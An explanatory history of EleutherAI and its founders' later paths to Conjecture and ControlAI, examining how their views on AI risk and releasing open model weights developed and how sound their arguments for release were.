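# How EleutherAI's founders and alumni came to disagree about AI risk and open models

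## EleutherAI, Conjecture and ControlAI: who they are and how they are connected

EleutherAI is a nonprofit research institute that studies large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and publishes its own models, data and code for anyone to use. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started it in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord. Volunteers there set out to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had presented a few weeks earlier. Stella Biderman has led EleutherAI since it became a nonprofit in early 2023.

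Two of EleutherAI's three founders, Leahy and Black, left for Conjecture, a company they had co-founded in 2022 to work on making advanced AI safe. Conjecture kept its research private by default. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, as its US Director. EleutherAI, where he had helped release some of the first large open language models, continues to build and defend open models.

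The disagreement is about two separate questions, how dangerous AI is and whether developers should make their models open, so it isn't simply between people who fear AI and people who don't. Someone who expects a catastrophe may want models kept closed, or may want them open so that researchers outside the big companies can find out what is wrong with them. Someone who thinks the danger is small may still keep a model closed just to sell access to it.

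The organisations' own statements show why the question of AI's dangers has to be kept separate from the question of open models. In its account of its mission, EleutherAI calls language models "both highly promising and potentially dangerous", then immediately rejects the idea that the employees of a few companies should decide their future. EleutherAI thus treats the danger as part of the case for openness. ControlAI wants to ensure that no company, foreign adversary or other group builds superintelligence at all, whether the system is openly published or kept in a company's data centre. This central demand addresses the danger, and it takes further argument to work out what it implies for open models.

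### Basic terms

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from what came before it. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, to improve these predictions. Researchers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, which is 175 billion for GPT-3.

**Open weights** means that the developer releases these trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and modify the model. The developer may or may not also release the training data and code. EleutherAI generally does, and uses the broader term "open source". For its Pythia models, it also published the checkpoints (copies of each model saved at stages of its training) and the order in which the models processed the data.

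OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and let people use the model over the internet, so it could see what they did and cut them off. A developer who has released the weights can do neither, because downloaded copies run without the developer's help. EleutherAI's early models came with the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and academics were not their only users. In a comment on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti pointed out that Palantir had shown EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B among three open models it was using. Palantir is an American software company with large military contracts.

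**Alignment** is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. It differs from making the system more powerful, but the two can be hard to separate in practice because a model that follows instructions better is also more useful.

**The scaling hypothesis** is the view that making existing kinds of model larger, with more data and computing power, is enough or nearly enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as humans across most intellectual work. GPT-3 was the best-known early evidence for it. OpenAI kept the design of GPT-2 largely unchanged, made the model more than a hundred times larger, and got a system that could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. People who accept the hypothesis see training a bigger model as a step towards AGI, so the decision to build one matters more to them.

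**Superintelligence** is an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual work. ControlAI's own definition concerns power more than ability. Its *Superintelligent AI* describes a system "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The two definitions would probably end up covering the same systems, but they aren't equivalent, because a program might beat every scientist at science and still control nothing. ControlAI adds that such AI could arrive before 2030 and that no method exists to contain or control it. A person could accept ControlAI's definition without accepting either claim.

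### The Discord server and its releases, 2020–2022

Leahy had tried something similar in 2019. As a student, he built a setup in his dormitory room to train a model like GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI was then withholding. The Discord group attempted a much larger model with more people. It attracted people who worried about alignment as well as people who liked the challenge of building something that a well-funded company had kept to itself.

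In 2020, the largest open model in the style of GPT-3 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI gave only selected researchers access to GPT-3 itself, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. Most language researchers also had a poor understanding of how to train models of that size. The volunteers needed text to train on, computers to train with and code that could spread the work over many machines. They made the dataset themselves. At first they used specialised chips lent by a Google programme for researchers, and from early 2021 they also used clusters of graphics processors provided by CoreWeave, a cloud computing company.

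| Release | What it is | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Text dataset for training language models | 825 GiB (about 886 GB) | December 2020 |
| GPT-Neo | Language models | 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters | March 2021 |
| GPT-J-6B | Language model | 6 billion parameters | June 2021 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Language model | 20 billion parameters | February 2022 |
| Pythia | Suite of language models for the study of training | 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 2023 |

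GPT-J-6B was the largest open model of GPT-3's type when it came out, and GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open-source language model of any kind. But GPT-NeoX-20B has only about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters, so EleutherAI never met its original goal of replicating GPT-3, if that meant matching its size. It did give the public a working model more than ten times as large as the biggest open model of GPT-3's type in 2020, along with the means to make more. The Pile, its training dataset, was the most widely used of its releases. Even Microsoft and Nvidia, which had ample hardware of their own, used it to train their Megatron-Turing model in 2021.

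Pythia breaks the pattern in the table, since its largest model is smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B. It had a different purpose, which was to let researchers study how an ability or unwanted behaviour develops during training. They can examine each Pythia model at many points in its training and know what text it had processed by then. By 2023 other organisations were releasing large models, and EleutherAI no longer had to train one just to have something to study.

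### Conjecture and the EleutherAI Institute, 2022–2023

Leahy and Black, but not Gao, founded Conjecture in March 2022, a month after the release of GPT-NeoX-20B. Leahy became its chief executive. Conjecture introduced itself that April as an alignment research startup. A year later *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a Clearer Thinking podcast episode with Leahy as the guest, described it as a company trying to make AI systems "boundable and corrigible". A system is boundable if its makers can set limits in advance on what it will do, and corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.

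The formal handover at EleutherAI came only in March 2023. EleutherAI's blog post announcing it listed Conjecture as one of three organisations that groups of members had left to start. The other two were CarperAI, Louis Castricato's lab for training models on human preferences, and MedARC, Tanishq Abraham's group for medical uses of AI. It was fairly normal for EleutherAI's members to leave and start organisations, so Leahy and Black's departure is only weak evidence of a falling-out.

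Leahy's farewell in the same post was warm. He thanked everyone and said he was handing "full control and responsibility" to trusted friends. He said he was leaving because AI was advancing rapidly while the alignment problem was "still far from being solved". He did not criticise EleutherAI's releases, though people rarely air complaints in a farewell on a former colleague's blog. He was to remain involved as a member of the new institute's board of directors, alongside Colin Raffel of the University of North Carolina. His seat on the board suggests that in early 2023 both sides thought they could go on working together.

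EleutherAI set up the institute because many core members had taken jobs elsewhere, and the rest could not keep up this kind of research on top of a forty-hour week. Donations and grants now paid for more than twenty regular contributors to work full time. The backers included Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion; Hugging Face, which hosts open models; Canva, which makes design software; two cloud computing firms, CoreWeave and Lambda; and Nat Friedman, a former head of the software platform GitHub. Several had a business interest in open models or in selling the computing power they need. Biderman became executive director and head of research, Curtis Huebner head of alignment and Shivanshu Purohit head of engineering.

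Biderman, Huebner and Purohit took over EleutherAI as it was turning away from building ever larger models. The organisation explained that it had started training large models because researchers needed hands-on access to systems like GPT-3, and in 2020 getting that access meant building one. With more open models available, it could return to the research it had wanted them for: interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), alignment, and the study of how models learn. It also planned to become "significantly more involved with the broader alignment community". The institute and its departing founder therefore agreed in print that alignment was important.

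They differed on how openly to do the research. In the same announcement, EleutherAI promised that it had "no intention of restricting access or hiding our research from the public", and Biderman liked to compare the group to an institute where anyone can wander in and listen to the meetings. Conjecture had by then followed the opposite policy for a year.

EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, still mostly on the public Discord server. It divides its work into open-source infrastructure, science and safety. The safety work includes safeguards meant to stay in an open-weight model even when someone with full access to the weights tries to train them away.

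### ControlAI and its founder

ControlAI was founded in 2023, according to its entry on the technology jobs site Built In (*ControlAI*). Its staff brief lawmakers, draft bills, work with journalists and run public campaigns. It does no research on AI models. It is a nonprofit company in Britain and has 501(c)(4) status in the United States, a tax status that lets nonprofits lobby without the limits that apply to charities.

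Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, and Leahy was an adviser before he joined the staff. Some press reports call Leahy a co-founder, but ControlAI's own pages credit Miotti. The staff list on its *About Us* page gives his title as "Founder & CEO", and the biography in *Andrea Miotti* calls him "the founder". Miotti also calls himself the founder in his LessWrong profile. ControlAI's page on its American work gives Leahy's title as US Director. An organisation's account of its own origins can be wrong, but ControlAI would have little reason to play down a well-known founder who now runs one of its main operations.

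Miotti had no part in founding EleutherAI, but the mistake is understandable because he is connected to it through Leahy's company, Conjecture. He was a technology policy consultant in Brussels until June 2022, when he became Conjecture's Head of Strategy and Governance, according to *Andrea Miotti*, an entry on the company-profile site The Org. His LessWrong profile also lists a series of posts titled "2022 Conjecture AI Discussions".

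Leahy also campaigned publicly well before he joined ControlAI. In March 2023, the month EleutherAI announced his departure, he signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That autumn, around the first international AI Safety Summit in Britain, he worked with ControlAI to press governments for a pause on AGI development. He continued to run Conjecture for more than two years afterwards. Since moving to ControlAI in 2026, he has led its American campaign, which informs members of Congress and their staff about the risk of extinction from superintelligence and urges them to support a global ban.

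## Alignment worries and hacker culture in the early Discord server

### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

The year before EleutherAI began, Leahy trained his own copy of the full GPT-2 model, which OpenAI was withholding, but decided not to release it. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to automate spam, fake accounts and false news. OpenAI said it wasn't sure the decision was right and called it an experiment in how AI researchers might decide what not to publish. Much of the press and Twitter took the decision for a publicity stunt, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post that shares its title with one of Leahy's essays and quotes him at length.

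Leahy was then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he explained that Google's programme for researchers had lent him chips for free, and that he had ended up with a more powerful machine than OpenAI's. He worked on the project for about 200 hours, mostly in a university computer lab, and spent €600 to €800. He had already published a smaller model, though still slightly larger than any version of GPT-2 OpenAI had made public. He wrote that he would release the full-size model on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

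In his 11,000-word case for release, he argued that a freely available text generator might make people better at dealing with misinformation online. He did not think software that detects untrustworthy text could replace this, because people would then have to trust the software instead of their own judgement. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* later cited his writing on this point to support its claim that delaying a release does not protect the information people share and rely on.

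Leahy asked for counterarguments, and Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked with him for about an hour. He came away impressed but still not convinced that he should hold the model back. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the alignment problem, then changed his mind. According to the LessWrong post, Shlegeris later confirmed that he wouldn't have talked to Leahy if Leahy hadn't announced his plan publicly.

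The argument that persuaded Leahy hardly depended on what GPT-2 could do. Somebody will eventually build a truly dangerous system. Researchers and companies gain by being first, so anyone who delays a release to test it risks falling behind, and fewer people will delay if their colleagues ridicule them for it. Developers therefore need a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before the dangerous system exists, and overriding OpenAI would have set a bad precedent even if GPT-2 was harmless. About a week after his first essay, Leahy announced that he would not release the model, though he still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2.

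The LessWrong post praised him for avoiding what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises when many people can each take some step alone, because the step happens as soon as the most optimistic of them misjudges it.

Leahy gave up little by this decision, however, because his copy didn't work well. In his *Addendum*, he reported that it scored 109.47 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. OpenAI's model scored 8.63, and lower is better. He had let his training and test data mix and had used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand. He now doubted that the model was as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. But he thought that someone could use it as a shortcut to a stronger model, and that releasing it would undermine his message in any case.

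One LessWrong commenter called the gesture purely symbolic, arguing that Leahy had made grand claims for a model that failed and that an essay on responsible restraint was his best way to save face. The post's writer replied that Leahy had held out after a friendly hour with OpenAI's staff, which is odd behaviour for someone who mainly wanted their approval. This is a fair defence of Leahy's sincerity, but the commenter was right that he gave up little, so the episode is weak evidence of what he would do with a model that worked.

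OpenAI itself published the full GPT-2 in November 2019. OpenAI noted in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that larger language models had come out since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a test case of a staged release.

By the following summer Leahy was trying to copy GPT-3, which OpenAI also kept closed. This time OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold the weights, besides any safety reason, because it sold access to the model and had licensed it exclusively to Microsoft, as the technology news site VentureBeat reported in early 2021. Still, Leahy had written in 2019 that researchers should respect each other's safety concerns "even if they ultimately turn out to be wrong". It isn't obvious why GPT-3 would be an exception, and EleutherAI didn't give its answer in writing until 2021.

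### A joke and some borrowed hardware

In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) traced its origin to an exchange on a Discord server owned by Shawn Presser, a machine learning enthusiast. Leahy had seen a paper that made training very large models seem almost possible, and suggested that they try it. Gao, who went by bmk, replied "this but unironically". They soon set up their own server, first called LibreAI and then EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. Nobody expected to get very far, but it was during the pandemic and they "didn't exactly have anything better to do".

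The group could try to train a model of GPT-3's size because Leahy still had access to Google's chips from his work on GPT-2. This was a lot of computing power for a hobby, but they calculated that the training would take more than two years. CoreWeave then approached them. The company, which mined cryptocurrency at the time and also rented out its hardware, wanted an open model like GPT-3 for its customers to use.

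Biderman explained the terms of the CoreWeave deal to members in January 2021. CoreWeave would supply the graphics processors, and in exchange EleutherAI would thank it loudly, distil the finished model (train a smaller model, cheaper to run, to imitate it) and publish the weights for anyone to use. Neither side would pay the other. She added that CoreWeave was excited about open-source code and "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

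EleutherAI thus promised to publish a model that it had not yet trained. In 2019, Leahy had trained his model first and asked for objections before releasing it. Biderman pointed out that the group had meant to publish the weights anyway, so the deal probably changed nobody's mind. But it made backing out later more awkward, because CoreWeave was providing its hardware on the understanding that the weights would be published.

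The first GPT-Neo models then waited several months for release because members thought of them as practice for something far larger and, by their own account, "promptly forgot about them". They put the models online in March 2021 and were surprised that people cared about such small ones. Leahy had called for a careful culture of delay in 2019, but members had not held these models back to test them for dangers.

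### Fun, resentment and the end of the world

Few of the early members came from academic machine learning. Most were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper in which five members described how the group worked. The five wrote that people joined because they wanted the public to be able to use and study a model as capable as GPT-3, and because they didn't want the dangers of such models to stay hidden inside companies.

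Ten members wrote short personal reflections for the retrospective. Jason Phang, a doctoral student at New York University, remembered strangers taking on a hugely ambitious project because, in his words, "wouldn't it be fun if we actually did it?" Shivanshu Purohit, later the institute's head of engineering, said he had been "one of the salty people" without access to GPT-3. Laurence Golding, a web developer, was bored, followed a link from Reddit and spent the next month collecting and processing data. Biderman described herself as a hacker in the original sense, someone who enjoys getting round the limits of a system, and said the group had pulled her out of a depressive funk. Leahy wrote about purpose, companionship and hope.

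Only two of the ten, Purohit and Gao, mentioned alignment or safety. This suggests that most of them didn't think of the server primarily as a safety project, but a light-hearted anniversary post is limited evidence, since people asked to celebrate a community will naturally talk about the people and the jokes.

In the same post, Gao joked bleakly that the group's situation resembled the Manhattan Project, but with a hundred-thousandth of the funding, a staff of "random nobodies from the internet", five Soviet Unions, and "atmospheric ignition" as the default outcome. Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb had worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere, but they concluded that this was extremely unlikely. In Gao's comparison, catastrophe happens unless somebody prevents it, and there are several rivals in the race instead of one.

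A member with the username Zermelane found the server "an unexpectedly terrifying place". People there chatted happily about their projects, and when a good benchmark result came in they joked just as happily about AGI taking the Earth apart. Other jokes required some knowledge of functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice that researchers connected with MIRI developed. The people making them had evidently read a good deal about AI risk.

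Both the excitement and the fear came from belief in the scaling hypothesis. The retrospective opens by mocking the "scaling-deniers" who were unimpressed by GPT-3, and Leahy told VentureBeat that GPT-3 was "strong evidence" that current techniques might be enough to build powerful models. To someone who believed this, a good benchmark result was both exciting and frightening because it showed that the method worked. That belief also gave members more reason to spend evenings debugging Google's software.

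Members who expected AI to cause a catastrophe by default still needed a reason to help build it. In early 2021, Leahy told VentureBeat that cheap, convincing machine-made text was coming whether or not EleutherAI released a model. He argued that the group could at least let academics and others with few resources study such systems, and do its own safety research on them. This argument depends on the premise that a small group's choices make no real difference to the pace of AI development. That was easy for Leahy to believe in 2020, when the group didn't expect to succeed.

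### Whether safety was a founding purpose

EleutherAI later wrote in its retrospective that safety research "was always a primary motivation" for its work. Phang and colleagues wrote that the group had focused on alignment and other AI risks "since its inception".

Members' statements from closer to the time support a weaker claim. EleutherAI's early project page, *GPT-Neo*, lists the "primary goal" as replicating a model of GPT-3's size and giving it to the public for free. People could have many reasons for doing that, including safety. Leahy told VentureBeat in early 2021 that EleutherAI had begun as "something of a joke", even though he would have had every reason to stress a serious purpose. He also gave safety as a reason in the same interview, so it was part of the public case within about six months of the founding.

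He told much the same story after starting Conjecture. In *Episode 3*, a podcast interview for the Open Source Initiative, he described "just some bored hackers" looking for something fun to do. As support and resources came in, they took the work more seriously and asked what they wanted to achieve. He remembered their answer as a kind of arbitrage. Training a large model is very expensive, but experimenting on an existing one costs far less. If EleutherAI paid for the training once, safety researchers and academics who could never have afforded it could do valuable work with the model.

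This is a reasonable safety argument for building a model, but by Leahy's account it came after the decision to try. A MIRI researcher had persuaded Leahy to take AI risk seriously a year before the server existed, but he started the group for fun and to get access to a model like GPT-3. Judging by his joke, Gao probably didn't think the danger was remote either. Black's messages in the retrospective are about software and model releases and don't reveal his motives. Safety became one of the group's stated purposes during its first year.

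The emphasis continued to shift toward alignment. VentureBeat had introduced EleutherAI as a grassroots group working to open-source machine learning research. A year later, The Gradient's *Connor Leahy on EleutherAI, Replicating GPT-2/GPT-3, AI Risk and Alignment* (2022) listed alignment first among the volunteers' focuses, ahead of scaling and open-source research. The server did have a section for technical alignment discussion and a reading group with its own curriculum. Phang and colleagues thought this focus set EleutherAI apart from comparable open groups such as BigScience and LAION, which had considered the harms of their releases but paid little or no attention to existential risk.

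EleutherAI was slower to publish alignment research than datasets and models. Its July 2021 retrospective lists one contribution to the wider alignment community, a post titled "Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling" on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment work. EleutherAI described the post as its first such contribution and a summary of many of the ideas its members had developed so far.

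Volunteers who joined after the founding had other motives. Purohit came to see how anyone could replicate GPT-3, and began to think about AI safety for the first time because everyone around him was discussing it. Gabriel Alfour, a programmer who had run a cryptocurrency consultancy, was already worried about catastrophic risks after using GPT-3 and joined EleutherAI after deciding to work on them, according to an episode description in Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of connor leahy*.

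### Research in public

EleutherAI published its finished models and did most of its work in public. It had no formal membership. Anyone could join the server, and all but a few administration and moderation channels were open to everyone. Participants rarely used voice or video calls, so nearly all their discussions remained on the server as searchable text.

According to Phang and colleagues, a member who wanted to answer a question or build something usually ran the first experiments alone, then recruited whoever was interested and asked for a share of the group's computing power. The project might get its own channel, where other members followed its progress and offered help. An idea could become an experiment very quickly, and some newcomers with little background in computer science became core contributors or led projects within weeks. This approach followed the example of open-source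 software, where many people read the same code and so find its faults sooner.

Members could make useful discoveries in casual conversation. In 2021, they were making pictures with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a description. One member noticed that adding "3d render" to the description improved the picture, and wondered whether "unreal engine", the name of software for video game graphics, would work even better. It did, making the pictures much prettier. This trick was harmless, but a discovery with dangerous uses would have reached the same readers just as quickly, before anyone could decide whether to share it.

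Phang and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders could take an idea from the server and publish it first, and that a company with more hardware could carry it out faster. They treated this as a problem of credit and called it "an acceptable sacrifice" for the benefits of working in public. For someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, it is also a safety problem, because the group would be supplying ideas to the companies it worried about.

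Phang and colleagues also worried about information that does more harm than good. They said they thought seriously about major releases, but "we cannot apply similar scrutiny to all discussion". Developers can deliberate before publishing a model's weights, but messages in an open chat are public as soon as they are sent. Leahy later described how hard it is for an open group to keep a secret. Phang and colleagues relied on community norms instead, and asked members to remember that their research might contribute to catastrophic or even existential risks. Such norms may influence people who write on the server, but they don't constrain someone from another laboratory who only reads.

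## The 2021 argument for releasing models, and the limit it set

EleutherAI gave its reasons for building and publishing a model like GPT-3 in a short 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model*. The post came out at about the same time as GPT-J, when people were worried about misuse of the group's models. A July 2021 news report, InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J*, attributes the post to Leahy, but the post uses "we" throughout and ends with a warning that it doesn't cover everything the members believed.

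EleutherAI called AI safety one of the most important problems to work on, possibly the most important, and acknowledged that people had often raised reasonable concerns about the project. But it had decided that publishing such a model would do more good than harm, because more people could then do safety research on it.

### The premises

The post makes three main points, which contain at least six separate premises:

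1. Some important safety research requires access to a large trained model. Interpretability researchers have to look inside the model, and some abilities worth studying only become noticeable in large ones.
2. Models of GPT-3's size are not "world-endingly dangerous". GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AGI had taken over, so there was still time to study such models before they became a real threat.
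3. More than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper about it, because the paper showed how simple such a model is to build.
4. Well-funded organisations will build similar models whatever EleutherAI does. OpenAI itself had estimated that it was at best about six months ahead.
5. The worst 1% of dangerous actors will probably do more than 99% of the damage, and withholding a model won't stop them.
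6. Secrecy is not security. Language models are only the latest tool for misleading people, a sort of "Photoshop for text", and society needs to study such attacks and develop defences.

The benefit of a release is research access, and the other five premises are reasons to think that the release does little harm. The benefit depends on the scaling hypothesis, which holds that the first AI to transform society would be a scaled-up version of existing language models, with no radically new idea in its design. EleutherAI took this possibility very seriously. If the hypothesis was right, researchers could learn something about the system they feared by experimenting on a model like GPT-3. Someone who expected dangerous AI to work quite differently would have less reason to want the model and less reason to fear its successors.

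GPT-3's harmless first year is good evidence that a model of that size won't seize power by itself. It is weaker evidence about what people would do with an unrestricted copy, because OpenAI could monitor GPT-3's users and cut them off.

EleutherAI supported its claim about replication with six examples. Two, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, were smaller models that came before GPT-3. The other four, from Google and from Chinese and Korean organisations, came out within about a year after it. Well-funded organisations did catch up, though it took them longer than six months. EleutherAI also argued that if random volunteers with donated hardware could build such a model, almost anyone could, but the volunteers never built one of GPT-3's size.

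The claim about the worst actors also assumes that the most dangerous people have money. This is plausible for propaganda, where a government can pay for its own model or hire a troll farm. It is less plausible for a model that could help a small group make a weapon, since the group might have no other way to get such a model. EleutherAI gave no measurements for either of its 99% figures, so they are best read as strong opinions.

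In its argument about secrecy, EleutherAI accused large companies of security theatre. It said that putting a model behind a paid service costs them almost nothing and lets them claim to have helped with safety, while cheap troll farms and social media algorithms do more harm. The complaint about motives is fair, but an imperfect barrier may still be useful if it delays misuse and people use the time to prepare.

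### The limit

The same post says EleutherAI would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might be able to do. A quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3 has, so the example placed no practical restriction on a group that was struggling to reach 20 billion.

EleutherAI set the limit because no one has experience with a model far larger than any before it. It was confident that models like GPT-3 were safe enough because people had already lived with one, but it said it was very unclear when larger models would begin to show dangerous abilities. The post doesn't explain what to do with a model only a few times larger than GPT-3.

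Leahy gave a stricter version of this limit in April 2022, when he and his co-founders announced Conjecture. A LessWrong reader asked whether Conjecture's rule of keeping research private meant he had changed his mind. He replied that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything, and that it would not release a model that was "SOTA-surpassing, or unprecedentedly large". This ruled out any model that surpassed the state of the art (SOTA), whatever its size.

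None of EleutherAI's models broke either version of the limit. By Biderman's count, three were the largest open models when they were released, but larger closed models already existed each time.

Staying behind the leading companies keeps a release from speeding up their race, but it doesn't make the model safe to release. The limit rises as those companies build better models. If the best closed model could help someone start a pandemic, an open model slightly behind it might be able to do the same. That open model would satisfy Leahy's condition, but EleutherAI could no longer argue that models of this kind are not catastrophically dangerous.

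In an interview later in 2022, Leahy said that some open-source groups related to EleutherAI believed in releasing everything, and that he strongly disagreed with them. He also said that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, although he didn't think so. He argued that EleutherAI's position had always concerned particular models, and that the reasons for releasing one did not automatically apply to the next.

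### Which premises depend on the date

| Premise | Does it depend on the date? | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Some safety research needs a large model's weights | Partly | Other organisations release suitable models, so nobody needs to train another one for this purpose |
| The models in question are not catastrophically dangerous | Yes | New models can do much more than GPT-3 |
| The GPT-3 paper did most of the damage | Yes | A release contains a method or ability that others don't have |
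| Well-funded actors will build the same thing anyway | Partly | Governments agree to stop them, or only one or two companies can afford it |
| The worst actors don't need the release | Partly | A model gives people with little money the means to do great harm |
| Secrecy is not security | Hardly | Evidence shows that delay gives people time to build defences |

Someone could accept every premise in 2021 and oppose releasing a newer model a few years later without contradicting themselves, if they believed that the newer model was dangerous in the hands of a small group or gave competitors something they could not easily have made themselves. They could still believe that publishing GPT-J was right. Today's open models are far more capable than GPT-3, so the fact that GPT-3 did no great harm is weak evidence about the harm they could do.

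People who still favour release can't rely on the 2021 argument either, unless they show that its premises are true of current models. In its *Year two preface* of March 2023, EleutherAI itself dropped the claim that it had to train large models to get access to them.

Of the arguments for release, the claim that secrecy isn't security depends least on when it was made, so someone who holds it as a general principle will find it harder to explain a later change of mind. But EleutherAI made an exception to it in the same post, saying that it would not release a sufficiently large model.

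### How EleutherAI put the case in 2022

EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B on 2 February 2022. EleutherAI's *Announcing 20B* (2022) has one sentence about safety, which expresses the hope that easier access to models of this size would help research on the safe use of AI. The announcement also described the model as a research artefact and recommended careful consideration before anyone used it in a product. On the same day, CoreWeave (2022) advertised the model for "businesses and researchers alike", available through a paid service called GooseAI. EleutherAI delayed the public download by seven days as a thank-you to the companies that had donated computing power, not as a safety measure.

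Black, Biderman and colleagues made the full argument in the accompanying paper, *GPT-NeoX-20B*. They wrote that transformative AI was approaching and would cause catastrophic damage if its goals conflicted with human values. They thought alignment research was far behind capabilities research and unlikely to catch up at current rates, and halting all capabilities research seemed infeasible to them. They concluded that work that helps alignment more than capabilities should reduce the risk of human extinction, even if it helps both.

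To show that this model would help alignment more, they argued that few of the people with access to large models worked on alignment, and that people outside the big companies could not do certain experiments at all. Querying a model over the internet is enough for some research, but interpretability researchers need to inspect and change its weights and internal activity, and many methods of controlling a model require further training. Smaller models could not serve as substitutes because some abilities appear only in large models.

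They gave two reasons to expect little effect on capabilities. The companies pushing hardest for more powerful AI already had better models. And the discovery that helped those companies most was that scaling works at all, which everybody knew by then. The first reason was sound. GPT-NeoX-20B was only the thirteenth largest language model of its type, and in EleutherAI's own comparison it averaged 49.3% on seven language tests, against 54.0% for the largest GPT-3 model. A slightly smaller open model from Meta scored 50.4%, so the release didn't clearly improve on the models people could already download.

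The second reason is harder to accept. Black and colleagues wrote that the practical details of building such models were easily interchangeable, as the number of successful developers showed, but earlier in the same paper they complained that many aspects of training large models were "effectively a folk art", known only to staff at a few private companies. If so, a group that publishes its training code, settings and copies of the model from throughout its training is passing on scarce knowledge. Companies trying to catch up might learn a lot from it, even though the leading companies would learn little.

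Leahy and Gao were two of the four people who contributed the alignment section, and Black led the model's development. So Leahy and Black helped make EleutherAI's most detailed case for releasing a model just before they adopted Conjecture's rule of keeping models private by default. That case had allowed for such a rule. Black and colleagues wrote that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", and advised anyone else with a powerful model to think carefully about what to publish.

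The April version, *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), added an argument about who gets to use language models. It argued that companies that called the models too dangerous to release wanted to stop other people from using them but did not propose to stop using them themselves. Yet governments and rich companies, it said, were far more likely than a random individual to do harm on a large scale. This is a strong reply to a company that sells access to a model it calls dangerous, but it doesn't answer someone who wants nobody, including those companies, to build the most powerful systems.

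The 2022 case comes closest to the later disagreement in its assumption that nobody can stop capabilities research, so safety researchers may as well have good models to study. A campaign for a worldwide ban on superintelligence has to assume that governments can stop the most dangerous part of that research. Someone who moved from the first view to the second would have to reconsider the release even if the technical facts stayed the same.

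### What researchers did with the models

By 2022 EleutherAI could cite research that had used its models or data. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues studied whether GPT-J had learned to do arithmetic or had merely seen the answers. They counted how often particular numbers and sums occurred in the Pile and found that GPT-J did much better on the frequent ones. This suggests that a good score on an arithmetic test may partly reflect familiarity with the training text. The April version of *GPT-NeoX-20B* noted that nobody could run the same check on GPT-3, because OpenAI had not released its training data.

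Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the GPT-Neo models and GPT-J to measure how much of its training text a language model can repeat word for word. They found that larger models repeat more, and that models are more likely to repeat a passage that occurs many times in the training data. This matters for privacy because training data from the internet contains personal information. The researchers benefited from having models of several sizes, all trained on the same public dataset.

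Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues looked for where a model stores a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They disturbed the model's internal activity, then restored it piece by piece to see which parts recovered the right answer. By changing the weights in one of those parts, they could make the model act as if the tower were in Rome. Nobody can do this through an online service that only returns text. Leahy singled out the knowledge-editing research from Bau's laboratory when he defended the release of GPT-J, and mentioned that Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, used the GPT-Neo models.

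These studies support the claim that researchers needed open models, some more strongly than others. Meng and colleagues did most of their experiments on the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and used GPT-J to check that the method worked on a bigger model, so they would have had a paper without EleutherAI. Razeghi and colleagues relied more on EleutherAI, but mainly because it had published its training data. They could have asked a similar question about GPT-3 if OpenAI had published that model's data, even if it had withheld the weights.

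EleutherAI also overstated how much early research had relied on released models. Black and colleagues cited three works as alignment research that used "our previous models", but one dates from 2020, before the group had released any language models. The April version of *GPT-NeoX-20B* lists seven papers on the limits and ethics of language models as work made possible by earlier public releases. One of the seven, by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, instead studies pornography and misogyny in datasets that combine images and text.

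EleutherAI also used large open models for its own safety research. *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* described interpretability as arguably the area where most of the group's recent efforts had gone, partly because machine learning researchers could take it up easily. So the releases increased the amount of safety-relevant research, but it is unclear whether that research will help anyone control a much more powerful system. None of the three studies above offers a method for doing so.

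### What the releases did for capabilities

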